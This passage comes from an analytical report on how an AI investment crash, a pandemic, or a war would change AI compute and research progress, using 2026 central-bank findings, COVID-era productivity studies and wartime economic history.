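The hyperscalers used to pay for nearly all of this with cash from their existing businesses. In 2025 AI companies' investment needs outgrew that cash, according to the Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report*. In 2026 free cash flow, the operating cash left after capital spending, turned negative at most hyperscalers, according to *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*, Realtid's summary of European Central Bank (ECB) findings.

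Large technology companies are still very profitable on paper, because depreciation spreads the cost of their chips over several years. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports a combined third-quarter net profit of about $142 billion for seven of them. It also cites a Bank of America forecast that hyperscalers could spend up to $1.16 trillion in 2027, which would result in a negative cash flow of about $163 billion.

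Borrowing fills much of the gap. The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to sell more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). AI companies also use private credit, which is lending by investment funds instead of banks. In its July report, the Bank cites an OECD estimate that AI's share of private credit rose from 9% in 2024 to 34% in 2025.

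Much of the debt never appears in the hyperscalers' own accounts. Typically, a separate company borrows to build a data centre and a hyperscaler promises to lease it for many years. The Bank of England puts hyperscalers' combined debts and commitments of this kind at more than $4 trillion. The ECB's figure is higher, with more than $4 trillion in off-balance-sheet commitments alone, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*. By comparison, the rating agency Moody's counted about $460 billion of direct debt at six companies in July, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending*.

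Chipmakers also finance their own customers. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends it all on the chipmaker's accelerators. The chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales, although no outside customer has paid for anything. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns in its foreword that circular financing makes underlying demand hard to gauge. In a crash, the chipmaker would lose both the sales and the value of its investment.

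OpenAI, Anthropic and smaller AI developers have no older business to fund them. They have relied on venture capital, large technology companies and sovereign wealth funds, including those of the Gulf states, and are now also turning to the stock market. Anthropic raised $91 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026 and said it might still need to borrow, according to The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026).

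### From falling shares to cancelled orders

Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, has said that AI investment could become a financial risk if markets overvalue the returns, profits arrive late or the public loses trust (EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026)). Sell-offs in 2026 had varied triggers. Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026) lists a Google technique for running AI with much less memory, a cheap Chinese model called Kimi K3, and a call by Anthropic's chief executive to slow AI development. In November the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 5.5% in a day after Democrats won the midterm elections. Investors feared that the Democrats would delay data-centre construction, according to Ya Libnan's *Investors wipe $2.5 trillion off Nasdaq as blue tsunami prompts AI fears* (2026).

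Two of these triggers were technical advances. A single advance can therefore raise effective compute immediately and reduce the money available for chips later, a combination that takeoff models don't include.

Falling share prices affect AI mainly by making money harder to raise. A company that sells new shares gets less for each, and lenders charge more interest. In the Bank of England's crash scenario, the gap between company and government borrowing rates widens by 3.5 percentage points, which would add $350 million a year to the interest on a $10 billion loan. Realtid reports that investors already demand higher interest from hyperscalers than from other companies with the same credit rating, especially on long-term bonds.

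Companies that depend on new funding every year would cut back first. They include AI developers and specialised cloud companies such as CoreWeave, which borrow to buy accelerators and rent them out. Some would fail, and stronger companies would buy others for their researchers and models. Chipmakers would lose orders but would still have to sell the accelerators already in production.

Data centre construction would take longer to slow. An owner who has already paid for the land, the shell and the grid connection will usually finish the job, because stopping would waste most of that money. Long leases have a similar effect, so the $4 trillion of commitments that worries regulators would also keep construction going for a while. Reported spending can also lag well behind decisions. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion in October because other companies were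 late in delivering capacity. At least part of Microsoft's spending therefore depends on when its suppliers finish building.

The timings below are rough judgments.

| Stage of a crash | Time after the trigger |
|---|---|
| Share prices fall | Days to weeks |
| Share sales and new loans become difficult | Weeks to months |
| Buyers reduce new chip orders | Three to nine months |
| Chip deliveries fall | Six to fifteen months |
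| Noticeably fewer data centres open | One to two years |

After a crash, compute would probably get cheaper, because failed companies' accelerators would come onto the market while demand from AI start-ups was falling. In *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, a fictional scenario from 2025, the price of compute instead soars during a slump that leaves most AI companies closed or in severe financial trouble. But the scenario also includes a trade war that cuts America off from most Taiwanese chips, and without a shortage of that kind the price should fall.

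### Half the spending for two years

In a crash, existing accelerators would keep working, as they would in a halt in chip supply. But the cost of renting them would fall instead of rising, so anyone with spare cash could get more compute for it. Owners would have little reason to switch chips off, because rents could fall a very long way and still cover the power bill.

A chip halt and an investment crash would also put different pressures on research. During a halt, a well-funded company could move chips from serving customers to running experiments. During a crash, a company that was losing money would be tempted to move chips from experiments to serving customers, which brings in revenue. Its research compute could fall even while the world's installed stock of chips was growing.

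An illustrative calculation shows how much growth a crash would cost. As in the 20-month halt, the installed stock starts at 1, loses 10% a year to attrition and would otherwise double every ten months. This means that deliveries in the year before the crash were 0.608. Assume also that a dollar buys 35% more compute each year. If chip spending drops to half its pre-crash level and stays there for two years, the stock is

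after one year: 0.9 + 0.608 × 0.5 × 1.35 = 1.31

after two years: 0.9 × 1.31 + 0.608 × 0.5 × 1.35² = 1.73

The table compares this with a milder crash, in which buyers spend half of what they had planned each year, and with a complete halt in deliveries.

| Two-year shock | Stock at the end | Months behind trend |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.28 | 0 |
| Half of planned spending | 3.04 | 8 |
| Half of pre-crash spending | 1.73 | 16 |
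| No deliveries | 0.81 | 27 |

Halving spending leaves the world with nearly three-quarters more compute than before the crash, but only a third of what the trend would have provided.

The final delay depends on how spending recovers. If spending resumes its old growth rate from the reduced level, the delay grows and settles at about 25 months. If spending returns at once to its planned path, then one year later the stock is only about four months behind. But this would require a tenfold increase in spending in a single year, which neither investors nor chip factories could manage.

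These delays are probably overestimates, because the trend requires spending to grow by 70% a year. If spending would have levelled off even without a crash, the stock would have reached only 2.7 in two years, and halving spending would reduce that by about a third.

### The telecoms crash of 2000–2002

The best-known precedent is the end of the dot-com boom. After the United States opened its telephone industry to more competition in 1996, companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable. Some claimed that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, when it was doubling about once a year. Engineers also learned to send many colours of light through one fibre, which multiplied the capacity of cable already laid. In 2001 and 2002, estimates put the share of American long-distance fibre in use at around 5% or less.

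The Nasdaq peaked in March 2000, but spending on networks fell later. According to the industry association USTelecom, American broadband providers invested about $118 billion in 2000 and more than $100 billion in 2001. Investment reached its low point in 2003.

| Measure | Peak | Low | Passed the old peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq Composite index | 5,049 (March 2000) | 1,114 (October 2002) | 2015 |
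| World semiconductor sales | $204 billion (2000) | $139 billion (2001) | 2004 |
| American venture capital investment | About $105 billion (2000) | About $20 billion (2003) | 2018 |
| American broadband providers' capital spending | About $118 billion (2000) | About $57 billion (2003) | Not by 2022 |

The figures are not adjusted for inflation, and adjusting them would make the recoveries look even slower. Semiconductor sales are probably the best guide in the table for AI compute, although chips go into so many products that a slump in one market has a limited effect on the total. Sales fell by a third within a year and took until 2004 to recover.

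Suppliers suffered because they had financed their customers. Lucent, a large American telephone equipment maker, had promised customers about $8 billion in loans and guarantees. Its revenue fell by about two-thirds between 1999 and 2002, partly because it had split off some of its businesses. Global Crossing had spent more than $10 billion on a worldwide network before it went bankrupt in January 2002. A Singaporean company later bought a majority stake for $250 million.

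The original investors lost their money, but the technology kept spreading. The fibre stayed in the ground, and its new owners could offer cheap capacity because they had paid so little for it. Google was buying unused fibre by 2005, the year YouTube was founded, and video traffic eventually filled much of the capacity left over from the boom.

### Why chips are a poorer inheritance than fibre

Fibre laid in 1999 can still carry traffic, and it has become more useful as engineers have improved the equipment at each end. Software can also speed up an old accelerator, but nobody can upgrade its circuits. If a dollar buys 35% more compute each year, it buys 4.5 times as much after five years. Cheap second-hand accelerators would therefore help AI researchers for a few years at most, whereas the fibre was still usable when demand arrived much later.

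After an AI boom, the buildings, power lines and grid connections would outlast the chips. The Bank of England's July report says most AI debt so far has paid for data-centre buildings and facilities, often with terms of more than ten years. Even these may become outdated quickly if they can't support the latest chips. JP Morgan expects the chips to need over $2 trillion of funding in the next five years, and lenders may hesitate because they don't know how long the chips will stay valuable.

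AI's defenders, including an analyst quoted by Investing News Network, point to another difference, which is that customers are already using the new capacity. Most of the fibre was unused when the telecoms crash came. But some of today's users are start-ups paying with investors' money, and part of the demand would disappear if that money ran out.

### Is a crash likely?

By 1 December 2026, according to *Is the AI bubble deflating, or bursting?* (2026), an index of semiconductor companies had fallen 45% from its peak, Nvidia nearly 40% and Oracle 70%. The S&P 500 had not fallen the 20% that defines a bear market. The hyperscalers' spending plans had hardly changed, but they dated from October, before the worst of the selling.

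Official warnings have become more specific as borrowing has grown. In October 2025 Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), compared share valuations to those of the internet boom. The IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, thought an AI bust was unlikely to cause a wider financial crisis because companies had not borrowed much. That argument is much weaker now, and Realtid has reported a later IMF warning that a debt-financed AI boom threatens world markets. The European Central Bank sees parallels with both the dot-com and the American housing bubbles but does not call AI a bubble.

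In its July report, the Bank of England estimates that AI companies make up about half of the S&P 500's value, up from a quarter in 2022. In its crash scenario, American share prices fall by 45% over six quarters and the British economy shrinks by 2.2%. British banks could withstand this, according to the Bank's stress tests. The scenario doesn't include a probability of such a crash.

*Crying Wolf*, an academic study described in *Is the AI bubble deflating, or bursting?*, used language models to analyse nearly 800,000 articles published in The Economist over 170 years. It estimated a probability of up to 97% that American shares were in a bubble at the end of September 2026. This estimate needs caution because the study also found that the articles implied, on average, a 20% chance of a major market collapse within six months, but one followed only 5.7% of the time. However, unusually intense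 warnings tended to precede poor returns, especially for the Nasdaq.

Optimists reply that the businesses are sound. Yardeni (2026), in *Tug-of-War*, argues that the fundamentals didn't justify such a large sell-off in November. AI shares had also recovered from several earlier falls in 2026. The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns* reports that in July, investors who had bought shares with borrowed money had to sell, which deepened the fall, but the fall did not spread to core markets. The S&P 500 now trades at 19.5 times its companies' yearly earnings, the lowest ratio in three years. That ratio offers limited reassurance because the chipmakers' share of those earnings depends on the spending that a crash would cut.

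Revenue growth is stronger evidence. Microsoft's AI products were earning $37 billion a year by April 2026, more than double the year before, according to City AM's *Big Tech results*. But Microsoft expects $170 billion of capital spending in 2026, so revenue has to keep growing for years to justify the investment.

The Daily Upside reports that Moody's considers the balance sheets of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft very strong, while S&P Global has downgraded Oracle to one notch above junk, the grade for risky borrowers. Failures among indebted companies are therefore much more likely than a halving of total spending, which would require large cuts by at least some of the four strongest. Those four might still decide to cut, for example under pressure from investors. Meta's shares fell by about 10% in April after it raised its spending plans.

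Takeoff forecasters should probably assume a higher risk of a deep fall in AI investment over the next few years than the 3.75% a year derived earlier from past share-price crashes. Valuations are unusually high, the hyperscalers now need outside money, and the whole supply chain depends on a few companies' plans. But forecasters should model a share-price crash and a spending cut as separate events, because the large falls in AI shares so far in 2026 have not come with a comparable cut in orders.

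### Would governments step in?

The American government has a strategic reason to help AI companies, because it sees AI as a contest with China. In August 2025 it took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. But when OpenAI's finance chief suggested in November 2025 that the government might guarantee loans for chips, the company quickly backed away from the idea. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there would be no federal bailout for AI, since other developers would replace any that failed.

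Lower interest rates would be easier politically but might not be enough. The Federal Reserve cut its main rate from 6.5% to 1.75% during 2001, but telecoms investment kept falling for two more years because the industry had far too much capacity. In 2026 persistent inflation led the Federal Reserve to raise rates for the first time since 2023, according to Investing News Network, so it has less freedom to cut. The November edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns that rising public debt is also reducing governments' capacity to respond to shocks.

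Military contracts and support for chip factories seem more likely than a general rescue. Banks would probably have a weaker claim on public money than in 2008. Euro-area banks, for example, had committed only €24.3 billion to large companies in the AI supply chain by June, according to UA.News' *ECB warns borrowing boom for AI infrastructure poses risks to euro area*. Rescuing lenders would also do little for AI spending unless someone wanted to order more chips.

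## How a pandemic would affect AI research and chip supply

A pandemic affects AI progress mainly by keeping people away from work. Some fall ill or die, some fear infection, and governments order others to stay home. A pandemic can also interrupt chip production and change how much computing customers want to buy. COVID-19, the only pandemic since developers began training large AI models, did all of this.

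### Research from home

*Quantifying the Immediate Effects of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Scientists* (Myers, Tham and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 4,535 heads of research groups in the United States and Europe in April 2020. Their average working week had fallen from 61 hours to 54. Research time had fallen more sharply, by 24%, because teaching and administration took nearly as long as before. The losses were largest in laboratory fields such as biochemistry and chemistry, at 30–40%, and smallest in computer science, mathematics, statistics and economics. Losses differed between fields by up to a factor of four, which suggests a loss of around 10% in the least affected. About a fifth of respondents spent more time on research than before.

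About 91% of the respondents worked at institutions that had closed to non-essential staff, but closure explained almost none of the differences between scientists, while having small children explained much more. The published version, *Unequal effects of the COVID-19 pandemic on scientists*, reports that having a child of five or younger was associated with a 17% larger fall in research time. However, only 1.6% of the scientists contacted replied, and those with strong feelings about the disruption may have been more likely to do so.

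Scientists' working hours had recovered to only 4% below their pre-pandemic level by January 2021, according to Gao, Yin and colleagues (2021) in *Potentially long-lasting effects of the pandemic on scientists*. But among the roughly two-thirds of scientists who did no work on COVID-19, new projects fell by 36% in 2020, or about one per scientist. The decline was similar in nearly every field, so closed laboratories can't be the main cause. Gao and colleagues think the loss of face-to-face contact may be one reason. Starting fewer projects reduces results only years later, so AI research could have suffered in ways that early data don't show.

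Software developers are a closer match than professors to the staff of an AI company. *Work from Home & Productivity* (Gibbs, Mengel and Siemroth, 2022) covers more than 10,000 professionals at an Indian IT company that sent everyone home in March 2020. The company tracked completed work, such as finished pieces of code, and software on each computer recorded active hours. Output fell slightly and hours rose, so output per hour fell by 8–19%. Staff spent more time in meetings and less time working without interruption. The drop in output per hour began as soon as they went home and didn't follow the rise and fall of infections, so remote work was the likely cause. A disease that made many programmers ill would reduce output further.

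Output held up elsewhere too. In *Does working from home work?* (2022), Shen compared activity on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, across places where governments closed workplaces on different dates. The closures cut each person's contributions by only about 0.5%. NBER's *Work Schedules Adjusted to Pandemic-Induced Remote Work* (2022) reports that the 15 million GitHub users studied worked 15–20% longer at first but returned to their usual hours in most countries by July 2020. Developers seem to have kept up their output partly by working longer.

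Developers' reports about themselves were less consistent. In *A Deep Dive on the Impact of COVID-19 in Software Development* (2020), 56% disagreed that they had become less productive. Another survey, summarised in *A Tale of Two Cities* (2020), found that both productivity and well-being had suffered.

Suppose AI researchers lost 10% of their research time for three months and 4% for the next nine. They would lose about 20 days of work over the year. If labour accounts for two-thirds of research effort, the share used earlier for OpenAI, progress would slip by about two weeks.

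### The chip shortage of 2020–2022

Chips ran short during the COVID-19 pandemic even though chip plants operated at more than 90% of capacity from the second quarter of 2020 to the end of 2021, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information*. Demand grew faster than production. Lockdowns increased sales of electronics when electric cars and 5G networks already needed more chips, and manufacturers had struggled since before 2020 to buy machines for making older types of chip. Factory fires, winter storms, energy shortages and COVID-19 closures then reduced supply.

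The worst shortages were of cheap chips made with old technology, including microcontrollers, sensors and the analog chips that manage power. A typical buyer's stock of the scarcest chips fell from 40 days' supply to less than five, so an American factory could have to stop production if a foreign plant closed for two or three weeks. The U.S. Department of Commerce reports that carmakers built nearly 8 million fewer cars in 2021 than expected.

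Accelerators use much newer technology, but they were scarce too. In February 2022 Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the company's supply constraints were most notable in its data-centre business, according to CRN's *Nvidia Doubled Workstation GPU Sales Last Year Amid Supply Issues* (2022). That business's revenue still rose 58%, to $10.6 billion, in the year to January 2022, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results*. Over the same year Nvidia's purchase commitments to suppliers more than tripled, from $2.5 billion to $9.0 billion, because it had to order further ahead. Data-centre revenue rose another 41% the following year, to $15.0 billion, according to Nvidia.

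These figures include networking equipment and reflect prices as well as volumes. Even so, customers almost certainly received more accelerators each year, though fewer than they wanted. No one knows how much faster the business would have grown with unlimited supply.

The shortage of chips made with older technology could also delay AI servers, which need power-management chips of this kind as well as accelerators. A missing part that costs a few dollars can hold up a server worth hundreds of thousands.

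### Demand for computing

COVID-19 raised demand for some kinds of computing. Nvidia's workstation revenue doubled in the year to January 2022, partly because companies were equipping people to work from home. The effect on cloud computing is less clear. Amazon's cloud revenue grew by about 30% in 2020 and 37% in 2021, but it had also grown by 37% in 2019, so the pandemic may have done little more than prolong an existing boom.

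Cheap credit was probably more important for AI. American share prices fell by about a third in February and March 2020, and companies briefly struggled to sell bonds. The Federal Reserve then cut interest rates almost to zero and promised to buy corporate bonds. By August the S&P 500 had passed its previous peak, and in 2021 American venture capital investment roughly doubled.

Some of the extra demand didn't last. Nvidia reported a 46% year-on-year fall in gaming revenue for the quarter to January 2023, although a slump in cryptocurrency mining probably contributed. Its data-centre sales held up far better.

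The next pandemic might not bring such a boom. AI companies rely much more on borrowing than they did in 2020, so a bond market freeze lasting several months would hurt them more. But employers with many absent workers would have a strong reason to buy AI services.

### No obvious break in training compute

Growth in AI training compute doesn't seem to have paused during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) estimates that training compute doubled every 4 to 9 months between about 2010, when deep learning took off, and early 2022. This estimate doesn't isolate the pandemic, but two well-known models allow a rough check. Google's PaLM, published in April 2022, used about eight times as much training compute as OpenAI's GPT-3, published in May 2020. That is three doublings in 23 months, or one every 7.7 months, which is within the estimated range.

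A halt of a year or two would probably show in such data, but a short delay would not. If compute doubles every six months, a six-month delay halves the compute of new models. Models released in the same year often differ in compute by a factor of ten, which would easily hide a halving. Extra investment may also have made up for lost labour, so the trend could be unbroken even if the pandemic slowed research.

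AI's share of chip production has also grown. The largest training runs of 2020 cost millions of dollars and used a tiny part of the world's chips, so developers could expand quickly by taking slightly more of the supply, even if total output stayed flat or fell. In 2026 accelerators take up a large part of leading-edge production, so a fall in total output would limit AI developers directly.

### Work that people can't do from home

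A pandemic that killed many young adults, as the influenza of 1918 did, would keep more workers at home through illness and fear than COVID-19, which killed mostly old people. About 3.6 million employed Americans were off sick in January 2022, during the Omicron wave, which was a record but only about 2% of those in work. Before COVID-19, American government planners assumed that up to 40% of workers might be absent in the worst two weeks of a severe influenza pandemic, including people caring for relatives or afraid to come in. The chip industry has no recent experience of absence on that scale.

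The effects in the table are rough judgments about what would happen if many staff were absent for weeks.

| Workplace | Work that needs people on site | Likely effect of severe absence |
|---|---|---|
| Chip plants | Repairing and adjusting machines | Output falls within days or weeks |
| Packaging and testing plants | Running and supplying equipment | Finished accelerators arrive late |
| Construction sites | Nearly everything | New capacity stops at once |
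| Data centres | Replacing failed parts | Computing power declines slowly |
| Power stations and grids | Operation and repairs | Little at first, then a risk of blackouts |

Governments can protect a few important sites. Yangtze Memory, a chipmaker in Wuhan, kept producing through the city's lockdown in early 2020, and grid operators in New York State had control-room staff live at work for weeks. Infection is fairly unlikely inside a chip plant, where workers wear full suits and the air is filtered, but it is more likely in dormitories and canteens. In June 2021, King Yuan Electronics, a Taiwanese chip-testing company, expected its output to fall by about a third that month because of an outbreak among migrant workers.

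Chip plants also need visiting engineers to install and service their machines. The lithography company ASML had forecast sales of €3.1–3.3 billion for the first quarter of 2020 but achieved only €2.4 billion, partly because of travel restrictions and shipping problems. Its sales for the whole year still rose by 18%. Chipmakers' own technicians can handle many repairs with advice by video, but installing a new machine usually takes a team of specialists. Longer border closures would therefore delay new plants more than they would disrupt existing ones.

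A pandemic would disrupt existing data centres least. Faults in the 16,000 accelerators or their memory interrupted Meta's Llama 3 training run about four times a day. If technicians stayed away for a month and every such fault disabled a server with eight accelerators, about 6% of the accelerators would be idle by the end of it. But if installed compute doubles every ten months, half of it is always less than ten months old. AI companies therefore depend heavily on builders and electricians, and a pause in construction would stop growth long before any existing data centre shut down.

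Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, give a 10% chance that a pandemic prevents AGI by 2043, where AGI means AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less and is already deployed at scale. At the 2.5% annual rate used earlier, the chance over 20 years of at least one pandemic with COVID-19's death toll is 39%. Their 10% would then imply that about a quarter of such pandemics delay AGI past 2043. That seems too high for a repeat of COVID-19 but more plausible for a deadlier disease, and they expect AI progress to make engineered pandemics more likely.

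### When AI does the research

Automated research would make AI progress less vulnerable to the absence of human researchers, but not to the absence of chip workers or builders. Suppose a severe pandemic cuts human research work by 40% for six months. If labour counts for two-thirds of research effort and humans do a share h of that labour, effort falls to

0.6^(2h/3)

of its normal level.

| Share of research labour done by AI | Research effort during the pandemic | Progress lost over six months |
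|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 1.7 months |
| Half | 84% | 0.9 months |
| All | 100% | None |

If the same pandemic also halves planned accelerator deliveries for those six months, the installed stock ends up three months behind where it would otherwise have been, assuming a ten-month doubling time and 10% attrition a year. The delay is the same whether people or AI systems do the research.

The table makes automation look safer than it is because it holds computing power fixed. Today a pandemic could reduce the number of people doing research while leaving their computers running. If AI systems did all of a company's research, they would need accelerators to run. Late chips would then leave the company with fewer researchers than planned and slow its experiments, and a long power cut would stop its research altogether.

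## Whether wars and crises speed or slow technological progress

A war can increase the money and staff available for research as well as reduce them. Between 1940 and 1945, American government contracts helped to develop microwave radar, mass-produced penicillin and the atomic bomb. Some people expect a war over Taiwan to speed up AI in the same way. They think the state would take charge of the leading companies, spend whatever it took and reach AGI sooner than a peacetime industry could.

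Economic historians disagree about whether wars and crises speed up technological progress, partly because they measure different things. A shock can change the total rate of progress across all fields, or speed up the fields the state wants while delaying others. It can also make an invention that was coming anyway arrive earlier or later, or change which places, companies or countries do the work.

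States wanted radar, and it advanced very quickly during the Second World War. Several countries already had working radar before the war, so the war mainly changed how soon better versions came. British scientists brought their most powerful microwave generator to the United States in 1940, and much of the later work took place near Boston. This does not show that technology as a whole advanced faster, because the physicists who worked on radar had stopped working on something else.

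An AI forecaster mostly needs to know how wars and crises affect the timing of progress in AI. A war that slowed technology overall could still bring AGI forward if the state favoured AI and the war didn't cause a shortage of something AI depended on.

### American research contracts, 1940–45

The best evidence that wartime spending speeds up research is in *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023). It examines the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which signed more than 2,200 research contracts with companies and universities during the Second World War, worth over $9 billion in 2022 prices. The federal government had previously funded very little outside research, except in agriculture. At the height of the war, it was funding the research behind nearly one in eight American patents, more than five times the prewar share.

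Gross and Sampat grouped American patents into clusters by county and technology, such as electronics in Middlesex County, Massachusetts. They compared clusters that had many OSRD-funded patents with clusters that had none, from 1930 to 1970. Patenting in the two groups had followed parallel trends before the war, which makes it more likely that the contracts caused the later difference. By 1970 the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40–50% more patents a year than the others. In Middlesex County, where the main radar laboratory was, electronics patents rose nearly thirtyfold during the war and fell back soon after it. By 1960 they were at ten times their prewar level.

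The gap kept widening for 25 years after the contracts ended, as other companies moved in or started up and the largest patent holder's share of each cluster's patents shrank. Neither the wartime contractors' own patents nor later government funding of the same places explains the widening.

These results show where patenting grew and in which fields. If a physicist moved from Ohio to Massachusetts, patenting would fall in Ohio and rise in Massachusetts, widening the gap between them without increasing the total. An international comparison partly avoids this problem. After the war, patenting in the most heavily funded fields grew over 50% more in the United States than in Britain and France. American invention had clearly shifted towards electronics and communications, but some of the researchers might otherwise have made advances in other fields.

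How the government spent the money also mattered. In the First World War, scientists had left their laboratories for war work, which disrupted universities and companies. OSRD mostly paid researchers through contracts with their employers, and it connected them to manufacturers and to the soldiers who would use the results. Gross and Sampat doubt that their findings apply directly to modern policy, because today's research system is larger and more global, and because many later attempts to create technology hubs have disappointed.

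### Would the inventions have come anyway?

Ruttan (2006) describes in *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* how military funding helped to develop aircraft, nuclear power, computers, semiconductors, the internet and satellites. He argues that each of these industries would have been "substantially delayed" without it.

Semiconductors are probably his best example. Bell Laboratories invented the transistor in 1947 while looking for better telephone equipment. By 1953 the US Army's Signal Corps was paying for about half of Bell's transistor development, and it also financed factories for several companies. As late as 1960, military and related buyers accounted for almost 80% of semiconductor sales. This demand gave manufacturers time to learn how to make semiconductors cheaply. The military also wanted a second supplier for its components, which spread knowledge to new companies.

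Ruttan relies on case histories, so the length of each delay is a matter of judgment. Most of his cases also come from the Cold War, when the United States was preparing for a great-power war that never came, and nobody was bombing its factories or cutting off its supplies. His evidence therefore supports the claim that decades of steady military orders speed up a technology, rather than the claim that a sudden war does.

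Military demand can also commit an industry to a design too early. In 1950 the US Navy chose a light-water reactor for its first nuclear submarine, and that choice led directly to the first American commercial plant. Experiments with other reactor types had ended by the mid-1960s, and nuclear power had stopped expanding by the end of the 1970s.

AI companies need a military customer much less than chipmakers did in 1950, because private customers already buy their products on a huge scale. Ruttan thought military procurement was unlikely to become an important source of revolutionary technologies again unless there was a major war.

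### Productivity in the war economy

American factories built more than 300,000 aircraft during the war, and many people conclude that manufacturing became far more efficient. Field (2025), in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, argues that it became less so. He measures total factor productivity (TFP), the output that a given amount of labour and capital produces:

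TFP growth = output growth − 0.7 × labour growth − 0.3 × capital growth

The annual rates in the table come from this work and from Field's *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (2023). The last column converts them into total changes.

| Period | Growth of manufacturing TFP per year | Change over the whole period |
|---|---|---|
| 1929–41 | 3.05% | +44% |
| 1941–44 | −3.7% | −11% |
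| 1941–45 | −5.1% | −18% |
| 1941–48 | −1.4% | −9% |

Workers did get faster at making each product, but the products kept changing. Suppose a factory learns to build one bomber cheaply, then switches to a new model that costs much more at first. Unit costs fall during both production runs, yet the factory may end up no more efficient than when it started. Shortages and hoarding of materials also slowed production. After the war, the United States stopped making most of these products, so much of what the workers had learned lost its value.

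The wartime figures are uncertain because munitions had no market price. A B-29 bomber cost about three times as much as a B-24, and nobody can say exactly how much of the difference reflected better quality. Field therefore puts more weight on the comparison between 1941 and 1948, when most factories were making civilian goods. 1941 was arguably still a peacetime year, since only about 5% of the wartime defence spending had taken place by December.

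His treatment of government-built factories is more open to question. They added 8% to manufacturing capital in 1941 and 32% in 1948, and some were probably poorly suited to civilian production. Leaving them out of both years would change the result from −1.4% to about −0.5% a year, which is still far below the growth of the 1930s.

Robert Gordon, the best-known sceptic, has argued that experience and new factories from the Second World War permanently raised productivity. Evidence from other wars gives this argument little support. According to studies that Field cites, American manufacturing workers were less productive in 1919 than in 1914, and the military build-ups for Korea, for Vietnam and under Ronald Reagan all reduced manufacturing productivity in their first years. *The impact of the Second World War on US productivity growth* (Field, 2008) also found that TFP in the wider private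 economy grew more slowly from 1941 to 1948 than before or after.

This is consistent with the evidence on research contracts, because TFP measures how efficiently factories turn inputs into goods and can fall while laboratories make important discoveries. The war also temporarily halted basic research and the development of civilian goods, according to the bookseller Schweitzer Online's description of Field's 2022 book. A government could cause a similar loss by ordering AI companies to drop their general-purpose systems and build targeting or code-breaking software. Their staff would get better at the new work, but some of that work would be useless for building AGI.

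### Scientists cut off from each other

The First World War split scientists into two camps, with Britain, France and later the United States on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. Journals arrived late, and conferences stopped or excluded enemy scientists. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues.

*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) measured the effect using lists of the world's university scientists and papers from 160 leading journals between 1900 and 1930. The share of citations that went to recent research from the other camp fell by about 85%. Citations to the other camp's prewar research did not fall disproportionately, which suggests that scientists didn't know about the new work, not that they refused to cite it.

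The study compared scientists whose fields had relied on the best foreign research with those who had relied on domestic research. American biochemists, who had depended heavily on work from the enemy camp, published about 30% fewer papers a year after 1914 than American biologists, who had not. Losing access to the top 1% of research did at least twice as much damage as losing access to the top 3%. The most productive scientists lost the most in absolute terms.

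A general disruption of university life would have affected both groups, so it can't easily explain the gap. The result also held when Iaria and colleagues left out chemists, many of whom were developing poison gas.

In a war between the United States and China, each side's AI researchers could lose access to the other's best ideas. Papers are easier to obtain now than in 1914, and some would leak through other countries. Leading American companies already keep many of their methods secret, so Chinese researchers would have less to lose. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek have published detailed papers and released models that anyone can download. If they stopped, American researchers would lose a useful source of ideas about how to train good models with fewer chips, just when they needed it.

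### Losing scientists and losing buildings

In 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities. A decade later, Allied bombs destroyed many of the universities' buildings. *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2016) used the two events to compare the loss of scientists with the loss of facilities.

Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely output normally varies). Losing 10% of its facilities to bombing reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations. Losing scientists, especially the best in their field, also did lasting damage, while the effect of the bombing disappeared in the long run.

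Some of the research Germany lost moved to other countries, so the dismissals changed where research was done more than how much was done. The physicist Hans Bethe, for example, lost his post at Tübingen in 1933 and later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, where the United States designed the atomic bomb.

The comparison doesn't carry over neatly to AI, because AI researchers can test very little without accelerators, whereas theoretical physicists could still work without an office. It may apply better to chip plants. Governments can pay to rebuild a plant, but they can't quickly replace thousands of engineers who have experience with its machines. An American government at war with China might also dismiss Chinese-born researchers or bar them from sensitive work. Many of these researchers work at leading American AI companies, and the German evidence suggests that losing the best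 of them would do harm long after the war.

Evidence from the current war in Ukraine is less detailed. Ganguli and Waldinger's *War and Science in Ukraine* reports that Ukrainian scientists' output of papers has fallen by about 10%, although the war has damaged 22% of the top universities. These early figures may understate the loss, because papers often appear a year or more after the research. About 5% of the most prolific scientists now publish with a foreign affiliation, and collaboration with Russian scientists has fallen by more than 40%.

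### Depressions and bank failures

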